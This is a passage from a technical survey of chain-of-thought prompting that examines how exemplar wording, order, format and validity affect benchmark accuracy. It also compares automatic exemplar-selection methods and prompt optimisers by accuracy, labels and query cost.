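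### How much the coin-flip gap can prove

Shum and colleagues cite the 28.2-point gap on coin flips as evidence that language models are sensitive to style, and warn that a bad style may cause a huge drop in performance. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because C's score is an average over five orders with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, which gives the average a standard error of about 5 points. If the scores are roughly normal, the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 42 points. The 6.1-point gap between B and C is no larger than its standard error.

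The effect of order also depends on wording. Reordering hardly affected scores with the original coin-flip exemplars, but it moved B's scores by 7.9 points and C's by 11.1. Someone who tried C's exemplars in a single order could easily have seen 60% or 82%, and would have judged C's style quite differently depending on which.

Exemplar order may matter less with the original rationales because they state a rule that determines the answer. They list the people who flipped the coin, give the number of flips, state whether it is even or odd, and base the answer on that. If a rationale leaves out such a rule, the model has less information for choosing between "yes" and "no", and the answers of the last few exemplars may influence it more. This is a guess. Wei and colleagues print B's and C's rationales for the arithmetic questions but not for the coin flips, so readers can't compare them.

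In preliminary experiments for the same paper, two coauthors could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, despite their best attempts. A third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly. The third coauthor may have found a better procedure rather than better wording, but in either case, one writer's failure is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

### Comparing wording with order

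Ye and Durrett (2023) compared the two effects more systematically in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They had code-davinci-002 write alternative rationales for each exemplar question and kept up to eight per question that reached the right answer. They then drew 16 random combinations, each with one rationale per question. For comparison, they put the human-written rationales in 16 random orders. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies in percent. ECQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense. In e-SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, answering "yes", "no" or "not possible to tell".

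| Task | 16 combinations of rationales | Range | 16 orders | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.7 to 66.0 | 8.3 | 58.0 to 64.6 | 6.6 |
| ECQA | 72.7 to 78.6 | 5.9 | 71.8 to 76.2 | 4.4 |
| e-SNLI | 60.3 to 80.1 | 19.8 | 68.7 to 76.2 | 7.5 |
| StrategyQA | 69.8 to 76.5 | 6.7 | 70.5 to 76.8 | 6.3 |

Ye and Durrett conclude that changing the rationales leaves more room for improvement than changing the order, but only the results on e-SNLI show this clearly. With 16 draws each, the ranges of 8.3 and 6.6 points on GSM8K could come from the same underlying spread, and the two ranges on StrategyQA are almost equal. All these ranges also include noise from the particular test questions, so the best of 16 combinations would probably score lower on new ones.

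The alternative rationales sometimes also changed the method. In one exemplar, a corn plant grows 2 inches in the first week, 4 in the second and 16 in the third. The human rationale adds the three numbers at the end, while the model's alternative updates the plant's height each week, from 2 inches to 6 to 22. In another exemplar, Honey earns $80 a day for 20 days and spends $1,360. The human rationale subtracts her spending from her total pay of $1,600, while the alternative multiplies her daily savings of $12 by 20.

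Both alternatives were among the rationales that Ye and Durrett's search program selected as the best for GSM8K. The researchers found 31 of 32 such rationales valid, but note that the selected ones don't always look better or more plausible to people. Evidently, people can't reliably tell which of two sound rationales will work better by reading them.

### Line breaks, labels and numbered steps

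Format is easier to isolate than wording. Fu and colleagues kept the steps of their exemplars and changed only what separates them. They scored each version on 200 validation questions per dataset, with these accuracies in percent:

| Exemplars | Line break | Full stop | Semicolon | "Step 1", "step 2" and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 58.5 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K, easy | 43.0 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
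| MathQA, hard | 42.5 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 |
| MathQA, easy | 34.0 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 33.5 |

With hard exemplars on GSM8K, line breaks beat the other separators by 8 to 13 questions. Chance could explain a gap of about 13 if two prompts disagreed on 20% of the questions. But explicit step numbers trailed line breaks by 13 questions on both GSM8K and MathQA. The combined gap of 26 questions out of 400 is more than chance would explain even with 30% disagreement, so numbering the steps probably hurt accuracy in this test.

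With easy exemplars, the choice of separator changed the number of correct answers on GSM8K by at most five, and semicolons did best on MathQA. The format mattered more with hard exemplars, possibly because they have more steps and therefore more separators. Hard exemplars did better than easy ones with every separator.

Fu and colleagues also changed the wording while developing their final GSM8K prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised validation accuracy from 43.5% to 48.5%, and later replacing the label "Q:" with "Question:" raised it from 54.0% to 58.0%. These changes gained 10 and 8 questions, so either gain could be due to chance. Switching to hard exemplars in the same series of changes produced a similar gain of 11 questions. A study that compares two sets of exemplars therefore needs to use the same labels and instructions for both.

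### An attempt to describe good style

From experience with many prompts, Shum and colleagues describe a good style as formal and detailed. They recommend explicit connecting words such as "so" and "that means", detailed reasoning within a single sentence, symbols where they fit (such as a dollar sign for money), and few abbreviations.

The Automate-CoT paper tested the effect of style on eight GSM8K exemplars that its selection program had picked. The eight were rewritten by hand in a worse style, with the same order, number of steps and difficulty mix. When the program chose between the two versions of each exemplar, it picked the original all eight times. The original set also scored 2 points higher than the rewritten set.

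A random choice would pick all eight originals only once in 256 tries, so the rewritten versions were probably worse. But the program had chosen the originals because they worked well together, and almost any edit to such a set is likely to lower its accuracy. The rewriting also changed several features at once, so it is unclear whether the connecting words, the symbols or something else mattered. On the full test set, 2 points is about 26 questions, and chance could produce that gap if the two prompts disagreed on 13% of them.

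Writer B usually fits the reasoning of a rationale into one or two long sentences, while writer C uses shorter sentences, connects them with "that means" and "this means", and keeps the dollar signs in the calculations. C's rationales did better on all four arithmetic benchmarks. This fits the advice about connecting words and symbols but not the advice about single sentences, though two writers are far too few to settle either point.

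The main weakness, which Shum and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have no rigorous definition of good or bad style and cannot determine what a perfect style would be. Their advice is therefore a set of habits to try, and a writer still has to test the result on validation questions.

### What the model takes from a rationale

Experiments with deliberately damaged rationales give a better idea of what matters in a rationale. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the original eight exemplars so that the reasoning no longer supported the answer. One exemplar asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. In the invalid rationale, the sister has 10 more than Leah, adding 35 gives 45, and subtracting an unexplained 6 gives 39, the correct answer.

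They also made versions of the correct rationales in which the steps were either out of order or irrelevant to the question. They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. The Bamboogle score, F1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Rationales in the exemplars | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle F1 |
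|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept more than 80% of its accuracy when the exemplars contained invalid rationales, and that its own solutions were usually sound when its answers were right. They conclude that exemplars mainly show the model what a step-by-step answer should look like, and that the model learned most of its ability to reason in its original training.

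Validity mattered more than this summary suggests. On GSM8K, the prompt with invalid rationales scored 9 points lower than the one with correct rationales, a gap of 72 questions. The two prompts' results differed on 196 questions, and the prompt with correct rationales was right on 134 of these. Chance would explain a gap of only about 28 questions. The invalid rationales kept 73% of the improvement that correct rationales gave over a prompt with no rationales.

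Putting steps out of order or making them irrelevant reduced accuracy much more. Replacing only the numbers with unrelated ones lowered GSM8K accuracy to 27.5%, and replacing only the words around them lowered it to 32.8%. Some of the drop from unrelated numbers may come from showing the model wrong final answers. Leah's exemplar, for instance, now starts with 19 and 31 chocolates and ends with the answer 21, which is wrong for the question.

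In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) also replaced the numbers, but in both the questions and the rationales, so the two still matched. They divide an exemplar into symbols (such as numbers, names and dates), patterns (equations or a repeated sentence structure) and text (the words that connect them). The table gives PaLM 62B's accuracy in percent. In the sorting task, the model puts a list of numbers in order.

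| Task | No rationales | Ordinary rationales | Placeholders for symbols | Unusual symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 (Greek letters) | 28.2 (decimals) |
| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 ("ACTIVITY") | 79.7 (invented players and activities) |
| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 ("DATE") | 44.5 (years after 3000) |
| Sorting | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 (Greek letters) | 80.0 (larger numbers) |

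On GSM8K, exemplars that used Greek letters in place of numbers worked almost as well as ones with numbers. Together with Wang and colleagues' result, this suggests that the particular numbers matter little as long as the rationale uses the ones in its question. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh report that changing the style and wording also had a modest effect, while removing the text or the patterns eliminated the benefit of the rationales. They think that rationales mostly show the model what form an answer should take and which symbols to copy into it.

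Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's claim that the exact symbols are mostly immaterial is too strong for the other tasks. Using the placeholder "DATE" removed more than half of the rationales' benefit on date questions, perhaps because the exemplars no longer showed a worked date in the right format. Using invented players and activities removed more than half of the benefit on sports questions, where the model has to recall facts about real players. Using larger numbers raised accuracy on sorting by 19 points, which Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest happened because the larger numbers made the task clearer.

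Newer models may depend less on these details. In Jin and colleagues' tests, mismatched numbers lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's scores by a few points at most, perhaps because the model could already solve most GSM8K questions without exemplars.

### Rationales in the model's own words

If exemplars mainly show a model what to write, the model may do best with exemplars that resemble its own writing. Chung and colleagues tested this by having models write the rationales for their own prompts. They compared these rationales with the dataset's and, for two models, with a stronger model's. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five exemplar orders.

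| Model and task | Exemplars | Dataset's rationales | Stronger model's | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 90 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 16 | 58.4 | not reported | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 90 | 57.4 | not reported | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 128 | 86.9 | 81.2 | 88.5 |
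| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 | 86.3 | not reported | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 128 | 91.2 | not reported | 94.4 |

The models' own rationales beat the dataset's in every row, though only barely for Qwen3-8B with 16 exemplars. This was true for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B even though the researchers had kept only rationales that ended in wrong answers. Chung and colleagues argue that a model can more easily follow reasoning that resembles what it would write itself, even if better reasoning is available.

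Results are less consistent when a model's own rationales are compared with a stronger model's. Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's rationales than with its own when the prompt had 16 or 32 exemplars, but worse with 64 or 128. With 16 exemplars, Llama scored 10 points higher with another model's rationales than with the dataset's, and only 2 points higher still with its own. Most of its improvement therefore came from using rationales written by a model, even a different one. The dataset's solutions may be too terse for Llama, or may lead it to end its answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read.

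Chung and colleagues also report that the advantage of a model's own rationales shrinks as models get stronger. The geometry results fit this, since Llama gained 9.7 points on average and the more capable Qwen2.5-14B gained 2.1. In number theory, however, the stronger Qwen3-14B gained 3.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 for Qwen3-8B.

Ye and Durrett's results give the idea only weak support. Random combinations drawn mostly from code-davinci-002's own rationales averaged 61.8% on GSM8K, compared with 61.9% for the human-written rationales. The largest difference on any of their four tasks was 1.2 points. However, the model wrote its rationales with the other exemplars' human rationales in its prompt, so the two styles may have been similar.

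They also tried picking, for each question, the rationale with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one most predictable to the model. Compared with the human rationales, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points on three tasks and lowered it by 2.3 points on StrategyQA. Choosing predictable rationales may help a little, but predictability alone is not a reliable criterion.

### Paraphrases and newer models

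Several tests from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to wording, though none changed only the wording of the exemplars. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing the test prompts barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's average score, and Hua and colleagues found that changing the template barely affected average accuracy on MATH.

In Hristov's experiment, however, models succeeded less often when they continued from a paraphrase of their own earlier reasoning. A paraphrase can lose a detail that later steps need, so anyone who has a model polish rationales should read and test the new versions against the old.

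### A checklist for writing rationales

The best-tested advice is about the content of the reasoning steps, and most of it comes from tests on models that developers have since replaced. It makes sense to get the content right before adjusting the style, and to compare any two wordings with the exemplars in several different orders.

| Advice | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use the numbers and names in the exemplar's own question | Yes, on text-davinci-002 | Unrelated numbers cost 21 points on GSM8K, though they also made the exemplars' answers wrong |
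| Put each step after the steps it depends on | Yes, on text-davinci-002 | Disordered steps cost 25 points on GSM8K |
| Make sure the reasoning is correct | Yes, on text-davinci-002 | Invalid reasoning cost 9 points on GSM8K |
| End every exemplar with the same answer phrase | Yes, on many models | Scoring programs can miss answers in an unexpected form |
| Put each step of a long rationale on its own line, without step numbers | Yes, on 200 questions per dataset | Numbered steps scored 6.5 points lower with hard exemplars, and the format mattered less with easy ones |
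| Try rationales that the model wrote itself | Yes, with 16 or more exemplars | They beat the dataset's rationales by 0 to 14 points |
| Use connecting words and symbols, and avoid abbreviations | Only all together | Rationales in a deliberately worse style scored 2 points lower |
| On yes-or-no tasks, state the rule that settles the answer | Not separately | Coin-flip exemplars that did so scored 99.6% and hardly varied with order |
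| If a prompt fails completely, ask someone else to write one | Only an anecdote | A third writer solved list reversal after two had failed |

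## The human work involved and the methods that replace it

Eight exemplars can be arranged in 40,320 orders. A writer who tries only ten of them, each with three lengths and three wordings of the rationales, has 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 prompts to test. Scoring each prompt on 200 validation questions takes 18,000 queries, and trying three difficulty mixes as well would triple that.

A program can shuffle exemplars, so varying their order takes no human effort. Most of the work is writing the rationales. Eight questions need 72 rationales to cover three lengths and three wordings, and repeating this for three difficulty mixes brings the total to 216.

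### What the queries cost

Fu and colleagues estimated that one greedy run on 200 questions cost about $6 to $8 in 2022, so 90 prompts would have cost $540 to $720. Prices then fell quickly. Shum and colleagues later estimated that each question used about 750 input tokens and 150 output tokens with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. At those rates, running 90 prompts on 200 questions each, or 18,000 queries, would cost about $26.

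For any other model with outputs of this length, the cost in dollars is

$$13.5\,p_{\text{in}} + 2.7\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the current prices per million input and output tokens. At prices of $1 and $5, for example, the grid costs $27. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per question, the same prices give about $464.

The highest-scoring prompt in such a grid also needs a second test. If any two prompts disagree on 10% of the questions, item-level noise on 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. By luck alone, the highest-scoring of 90 equally good prompts would then score about 4 points above their average.

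### How long the writing takes

Published accounts describe the human effort but don't report how long it took. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, call annotating eight exemplars "trivial". Shum and colleagues call the annotation process "nontrivial" and automate it for that reason. Shizhe Diao and Tong Zhang co-wrote both papers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, also call the effort nontrivial.

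The two descriptions may refer to different jobs. Diao and Wang's annotator wrote each rationale once, without trial and error, while Shum's team had in mind a writer who revises and tests the prompt until it works well. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) still describes prompt design as costly human trial and error, though it cites papers from 2021 for this.

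### Automate-CoT: learning which exemplar goes where

Automate-CoT, the system that Shum and colleagues built, needs questions with known answers but no written reasoning. It works in three stages:

1. The model writes one rationale for each of a set of training questions. Its prompt contains either a few hand-written exemplars or only "Let's think step by step".
2. The program discards every rationale whose final answer is wrong, and keeps 100 of the rest as a pool.
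3. The program learns which exemplar from the pool to put in each slot of the prompt, using 100 training questions. It then keeps the combination that scores best on 100 validation questions.

The third stage uses a policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that needs only the scores of the prompts it tries, not access to the model's internals. Each slot $i$ has a list of probabilities $p_i$, one for each exemplar in the pool. The program draws $I$ complete prompts from these probabilities and measures the loss $L_k$ of each, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. It then updates every slot:

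$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\left(L_k - \bar{L}\right)\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)}), \qquad p_i \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}(p_i - \eta\, g_i)$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of the $I$ prompts, $t_i^{(k)}$ is the exemplar that prompt $k$ had in slot $i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The projection keeps the probabilities nonnegative and makes them add up to 1. An exemplar becomes more likely in a slot if the prompts that had it there did better than average, and less likely if they did worse.

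Suppose a slot has three candidates, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. The program draws two prompts. The one with A in this slot has a loss of 0.4, and the one with B has a loss of 0.8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the update raises A's probability to 0.45, lowers B's to 0.21 and leaves C's at 0.33.

Each slot has its own probabilities, so the method can learn that an exemplar works well in the last position, but it cannot directly represent that one exemplar works well only after another. It also needs a service that returns token probabilities.

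Discarding wrong answers removes most, but not all, bad rationales. One of the eight exemplars that the program chose for GSM8K is about Leah, who earns $28, spends $4 and saves half of the rest. The rationale gives her savings as 28 − 4 / 2 = 12, although the left side equals 26 as written. The filter is weaker on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is often right.

The third stage uses 200 labelled questions, and building the pool also requires labels. If the model solves 63% of the questions, collecting 100 correct rationales takes about 160 labelled questions, so the total could reach about 360 if the two sets don't overlap.

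Shum and colleagues estimate a cost of $4.70 for 3,300 queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, though a table in the same appendix gives $6.60. The estimate assumes three passes through the training questions. Their main experiments used five, which would take 5,500 queries by the same arithmetic. Both query counts are far below the grid's 18,000, and nobody has to write 72 rationales.

### How much Automate-CoT gained

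On GSM8K, Automate-CoT raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 63.1% with the original eight exemplars to 67.6%, averaged over three runs. This is about 59 more correct answers. Across all 11 tasks, which include some that need little reasoning, the average rose from 74.2% to 76.9%. With self-consistency, GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.4%.

The 63.1% comes from Wei and colleagues' paper and is higher than the 59.4% to 61.8% that other experiments measured for the same model and exemplars, so using it as the comparison doesn't exaggerate the new method's gain. However, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and replacing "Q:" with "Question:" raised Automate-CoT's score by another 2.2 points, about half as much as the whole search did.

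On GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 63.1% with the original exemplars, 66.4% with exemplars picked by clustering, and 68.0% with exemplars picked by Automate-CoT's policy gradient. Clustering therefore achieved two thirds of the gain without the policy gradient. Over all 11 tasks, however, clustering averaged only 0.2 points more than the original exemplars, while Automate-CoT averaged 2.8 more.

Automate-CoT needs a large enough pool of candidate exemplars to choose from. With 10 candidates, it did no better than the original exemplars and sometimes did worse, but with 20 or more it beat them. Accuracy tended to keep rising up to 150 candidates, the largest pool Shum and colleagues tried. Drawing new training questions changed accuracy little. Three draws gave between 67.25% and 67.93% on GSM8K.

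They also reshuffled the chosen exemplars five times. These orders scored 66.6% to 67.8% on GSM8K, averaging 67.1%, while the chosen order scored 68.4%. (The paper prints an average of 67.3%, which includes the chosen order.) The chosen exemplars beat the original eight by 5.3 points in the chosen order and by an average of 4.0 points when reshuffled, so the order accounts for at most about 1.3 points, or 17 questions.

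Even the 1.3 points are uncertain. The five reshuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which item-level noise on 1,319 questions could produce by itself, and 68.4% is higher than any of the three runs with different training questions. But the chosen order also beat all five reshuffles on SVAMP and on last-letter concatenation, which would be unlikely if it were no better than the others. SVAMP used the GSM8K exemplars, so the three results are closer to two independent ones.

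Automate-CoT hardly needs hand-written exemplars to start from. When text-davinci-002 wrote the first rationales without any exemplars, the final prompt scored 49.1% on GSM8K, compared with 49.7% for the usual version and 46.9% for the original eight exemplars. The SVAMP results of this test are unreliable because the scores for the original exemplars and Automate-CoT, 73.5% and 76.1%, are identical to the paper's main results for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The main results for SVAMP are 68.9% and 73.3%.

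### Auto-CoT: no labels and almost no queries

Auto-CoT, by Zhang and colleagues, needs only a set of questions without answers. It uses an embedding model to group similar questions into clusters, one for each exemplar the prompt needs, usually eight. In each cluster, it starts with the question nearest the centre and has the language model answer it after "Let's think step by step". If the question has at most 60 tokens and the rationale at most five steps, they become an exemplar. Otherwise, Auto-CoT tries the next nearest question. With eight clusters, this can take as few as eight queries.

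Auto-CoT uses clusters to limit the damage from wrong rationales, which it cannot detect. For example, a chef has to cook nine potatoes, has already cooked seven, and needs three minutes for each. When asked how long the rest will take, the model calculated the time for all nine instead, and wrongly gave 21 minutes rather than 27. When a search program filled the prompt with similar potato questions, all answered with the total time, the model made the same mistake on the test question.

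Zhang and colleagues retested text-davinci-002 on the 128 MultiArith questions it got wrong without exemplars. It missed 46.9% of them when the exemplars were the most similar questions, and 25.8% when the exemplars were chosen at random. The mistakes also tended to occur together, and the model got 52.3% of the questions in one cluster wrong. Taking one question from each cluster means that most exemplars come from outside such a cluster.

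Auto-CoT is useful because it roughly matched hand-written exemplars with no labels and few queries. With text-davinci-002, it scored 47.9% on GSM8K, against 46.9% for hand-written exemplars, a difference of 13 questions. With code-davinci-002, it scored 3.4 points higher on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%) and 3.6 points lower on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%). However, Wei and colleagues reported 63.1% on GSM8K with the same model and hand-written exemplars, which is slightly higher than Auto-CoT's score.

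### Active-Prompt: choosing what a person should write

Active-Prompt chooses which questions to use as examples, but a person still writes the rationales and answers. The model first answers up to 1,000 training questions ten times each, which takes up to 10,000 queries. The person then annotates the questions on which the model was least certain. For GSM8K, there are eight.

The simplest measure of uncertainty is disagreement, the number of different answers divided by the number of attempts. Another is entropy, which also depends on how often each answer occurs:

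$$u = -\sum_j P(a_j)\ln P(a_j)$$

If the model gives one answer seven times, another twice and a third once, disagreement is 0.3 and entropy is 0.80. If the three answers occur four, three and three times, disagreement is still 0.3, but entropy rises to 1.09. Entropy is therefore more useful for yes-or-no questions, which often have the same disagreement because only two answers are possible.

Diao and colleagues included a good control, in which the same person wrote rationales for randomly chosen questions. All the GSM8K accuracies below are percentages obtained using self-consistency with 40 samples.

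| Model | Original eight | Random questions | Most disagreement | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 58.2 | 63.9 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 |

For code-davinci-002, new exemplars on random questions barely helped, while choosing the questions by disagreement added 3.6 points. Comparing one random set with one selected set gives weak evidence, because two random sets can easily differ by about 3 points on GSM8K. But selection by disagreement also beat random questions on the four other tasks for which the annotator wrote separate exemplars, and five wins out of five would happen by chance only once in 32 tries. Part of the gain may come from difficulty, since questions a model is unsure about are likely to be hard.

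The annotator's wording still matters. When Diao and colleagues replaced their annotator's rationales with the solutions that come with GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, or about 24 more correct answers. A dataset that already has written solutions may not need new rationales.

### Searching over rationales without labels

Ye and Durrett start with exemplars that already have human-written rationales and search for better wordings of those rationales. With up to eight candidate rationales for each of eight exemplars, there can be as many as $8^8$, or nearly 17 million, combinations. Evaluating each one requires running the model on 256 questions, so the search cannot test them all.

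The 256 questions have no answers, so the model answers each one with 48 random combinations of rationales, and the most common answer becomes the label. The program then picks out promising combinations using two scores that take less compute. One is the accuracy of each rationale as the only exemplar in the prompt, and the other is how probable each rationale makes the remaining exemplars. The program runs the best 16 combinations by each score on all 256 questions and keeps the one that agrees most with the labels.

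With these settings, labelling and final scoring take about 20,500 full-length queries, and scoring with a single exemplar adds about 20,000 short ones. On GSM8K, the search raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 62.6% to 66.0%, averaged over four sets of exemplars. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on e-SNLI but only 0.3 on StrategyQA.

Much of this gain comes simply from trying many combinations. Random combinations reached 64.6% on GSM8K with the same budget, so the two scores that take less compute added 1.4 of the 3.4 points. The gain also shrinks with self-consistency. In a test on one set of exemplars, the new rationales were 3.1 points better with a vote over five samples and 1.1 points better with 40.

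If most combinations lead the model to the same wrong answer, a majority vote will label that answer correct, and the search will favor prompts that repeat it.

### Labels, queries and writing compared

The table includes only the work of building an eight-exemplar prompt for GSM8K. The accuracies are for code-davinci-002, and each method's starting accuracy is the baseline used in its own paper.

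| Method | Known answers | Queries | Rationales a person writes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 90 prompts | 200, plus the exemplars' own | 18,000 | 72 | not tested |
| Auto-CoT | None | 8 or somewhat more | None | 59.4 to 62.8 |
| Automate-CoT | 200, plus those for the pool | About 5,500, plus those for the pool | 8 or none | 63.1 to 67.6 |
| Active-Prompt | 8, which the person supplies | Up to 10,000 | 8, plus up to 8 to start | 78.0 to 82.2 or 83.4, with voting |
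| Ye and Durrett | 8 | About 40,500, half of them short | 8 | 62.6 to 66.0 |

The gains are all between 3 and 6 points, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the baselines, exemplars and decoding differ. Even the same baseline's score can vary widely between papers. For the original eight exemplars on gpt-3.5-turbo, Shum and colleagues report 63.1% on GSM8K, while Diao and colleagues report 74.2% with one version of the model and 80.1% with another.

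### Optimisers that also rewrite the instruction

Newer optimisers search over the whole prompt, including the instruction. The best-known one that chooses exemplars and instructions together is MIPROv2, part of the DSPy programming framework. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), MIPROv2 builds a statistical model that predicts how well a combination of instruction and exemplars will score, and uses the predictions to choose which combinations to try next. This takes far fewer queries than testing every combination.

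It still needs labelled questions. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) ran the "light" version of its predecessor, MIPRO, with up to 200 training and 300 validation questions, a number it described as economical in practice. That total of up to 500 is more than the 200 used by Automate-CoT.

*CAPO* (2025) also searches over instructions and exemplars together, repeatedly varying the prompts and keeping the better ones. It saves queries by racing, which drops a candidate once it has clearly fallen behind instead of testing it on every question. Racing would also help with the grid. Testing 90 prompts on 50 questions, the best 30 on another 50 and the best 10 on another 100 takes 7,000 queries instead of 18,000. A good prompt could drop out early, though, because item-level noise on 50 questions is about 3 points even when prompts disagree on only 10% of them.

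Other optimisers leave exemplars out. GEPA has a language model read the task model's mistakes and propose a better instruction. *GEPA* (2025) compared it with MIPROv2 on six tasks, using GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B. GEPA scored higher with both models, and improved on the starting prompts by 13.33% overall, against 5.64% for MIPROv2. Earlier work had often found that optimising exemplars helped more than optimising instructions. *GEPA* attributes the different result mainly to newer models, which follow instructions better and can reflect on their own mistakes, and partly to GEPA's design.

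This fits the finding that recent models often do as well with a good instruction as with exemplars. But GEPA and MIPROv2 also search in different ways, so the comparison can't show that exemplars add little. *CAPO* comes closer to isolating their effect because it switched exemplars off within a single optimiser. Exemplars contributed substantially, especially on complex tasks, although the optimiser still did well without them. They also made the prompts longer.

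Both kinds of optimiser remain in use. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) used MIPROv2 and GEPA as reference methods. *RLPE* (2026) used GEPA and TextGrad, another optimiser that revises prompts from written feedback, and had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol propose the revisions. The toolkit *promptolution* (2025) can add exemplars after running an optimiser that ignores them, either by choosing them at random or by trying several random sets.

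GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B both date from 2025, so the size of GEPA's lead may not carry over to models from late 2026.

### Which choices remain

None of the four exemplar methods determines every choice. The table shows how each one handles the order, length, difficulty and wording of the exemplars.

| Method | Order | Length | Difficulty mix | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate-CoT | Searched | Searched within the pool | Searched within the pool | Searched within the pool |
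| Auto-CoT | Not searched | At most five steps | Short questions only | The model's own |
| Active-Prompt | Not searched | Left to the writer | Favours uncertain questions | Left to the writer |
| Ye and Durrett | Not searched | Searched among the candidates | Fixed by the starting exemplars | Searched among the candidates |

Automate-CoT covers the most factors, but it picks one good arrangement and does not make the model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Results still varied when Shum and colleagues reshuffled the chosen exemplars. The search is also limited to its pool, so if the model writes every rationale in the same style, the search can't show whether another style works better.

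Each method also adds settings, and some matter as much as the choices the method replaces. The clearest case is Active-Prompt's measure of uncertainty. On GSM8K, accuracy was 83.4% with entropy and 75.2% with variance, which measures how far apart the numerical answers are. This 8.2-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three human writers on any arithmetic benchmark in Wei and colleagues' tests. Choosing questions by variance also did worse than choosing them at random.

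The best setting can also depend on the task. In Ye and Durrett's search, the score based on probability helped most on ECQA but did worse than random combinations on e-SNLI, so they take candidates from both scores. Auto-CoT's limits of 60 tokens and five steps suit school arithmetic but would exclude the nine-step exemplars that help on hard questions.

GEPA avoids all four choices when its final prompt has no exemplars. The result then depends on the wording of the instruction, the model that proposes revisions and the questions used for validation.

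### How much to automate

Auto-CoT takes little enough effort to be worth trying first when there are no labelled questions, and a person can read its eight rationales and replace the wrong ones. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions can use a simple version of Automate-CoT by having the model write the rationales, discarding those with wrong answers, and scoring random sets from the rest. This needs no policy gradient or token probabilities. Ye and Durrett's random combinations achieved more than half of their full method's gain on GSM8K, which suggests that random search can provide much of the benefit. If the task has few labels and unusual content, a person's time is probably best spent on the questions where the model's answers differ most.

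Ye and Durrett estimate that their search takes about as much compute as running self-consistency on 500 questions, after which each new question takes the same compute as before. Self-consistency uses more compute on every question but improves accuracy much more. In their tests on GSM8K, a vote over 40 samples with the original rationales reached 80.1%, while greedy decoding with the optimised ones reached 66.0%. Voting is therefore the better use of the same compute for a few hundred questions. A search makes more sense for a prompt that will answer many thousands of questions, where 40 samples for each would take too much compute.

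## Comparing prompting methods fairly

The automatic methods beat hand-written exemplars by 3 to 6 points on GSM8K. Small prompt edits unrelated to the method can change accuracy by as much. A comparison is therefore informative only if both methods get the same edits, the same tuning and the same number of attempts, since more attempts make a high score by chance more likely.

### How much of a gain belongs to the method

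Fu and colleagues made several changes between the original eight exemplars and their final prompt, and published the effect of each. The table shows percent accuracy on 200 GSM8K validation questions, with each change added to those above it.

| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight exemplars | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| Add "Let's think step by step" | 48.5 | 61.0, with the "Question:" label |
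| Switch to hard exemplars | 54.0 | 67.0 |
| Write "Question:" for "Q:" | 58.0 | already included |
| Let only the longest solutions vote | does not apply | 71.0 |

With greedy decoding, the final prompt scored 14.5 points higher than the original. Hard exemplars, the method the paper proposes, contributed 5.5 points, the added sentence 5.0 and the new label 4.0. Someone who compared only the original and final prompts would credit the method with about 2.6 times its measured effect.

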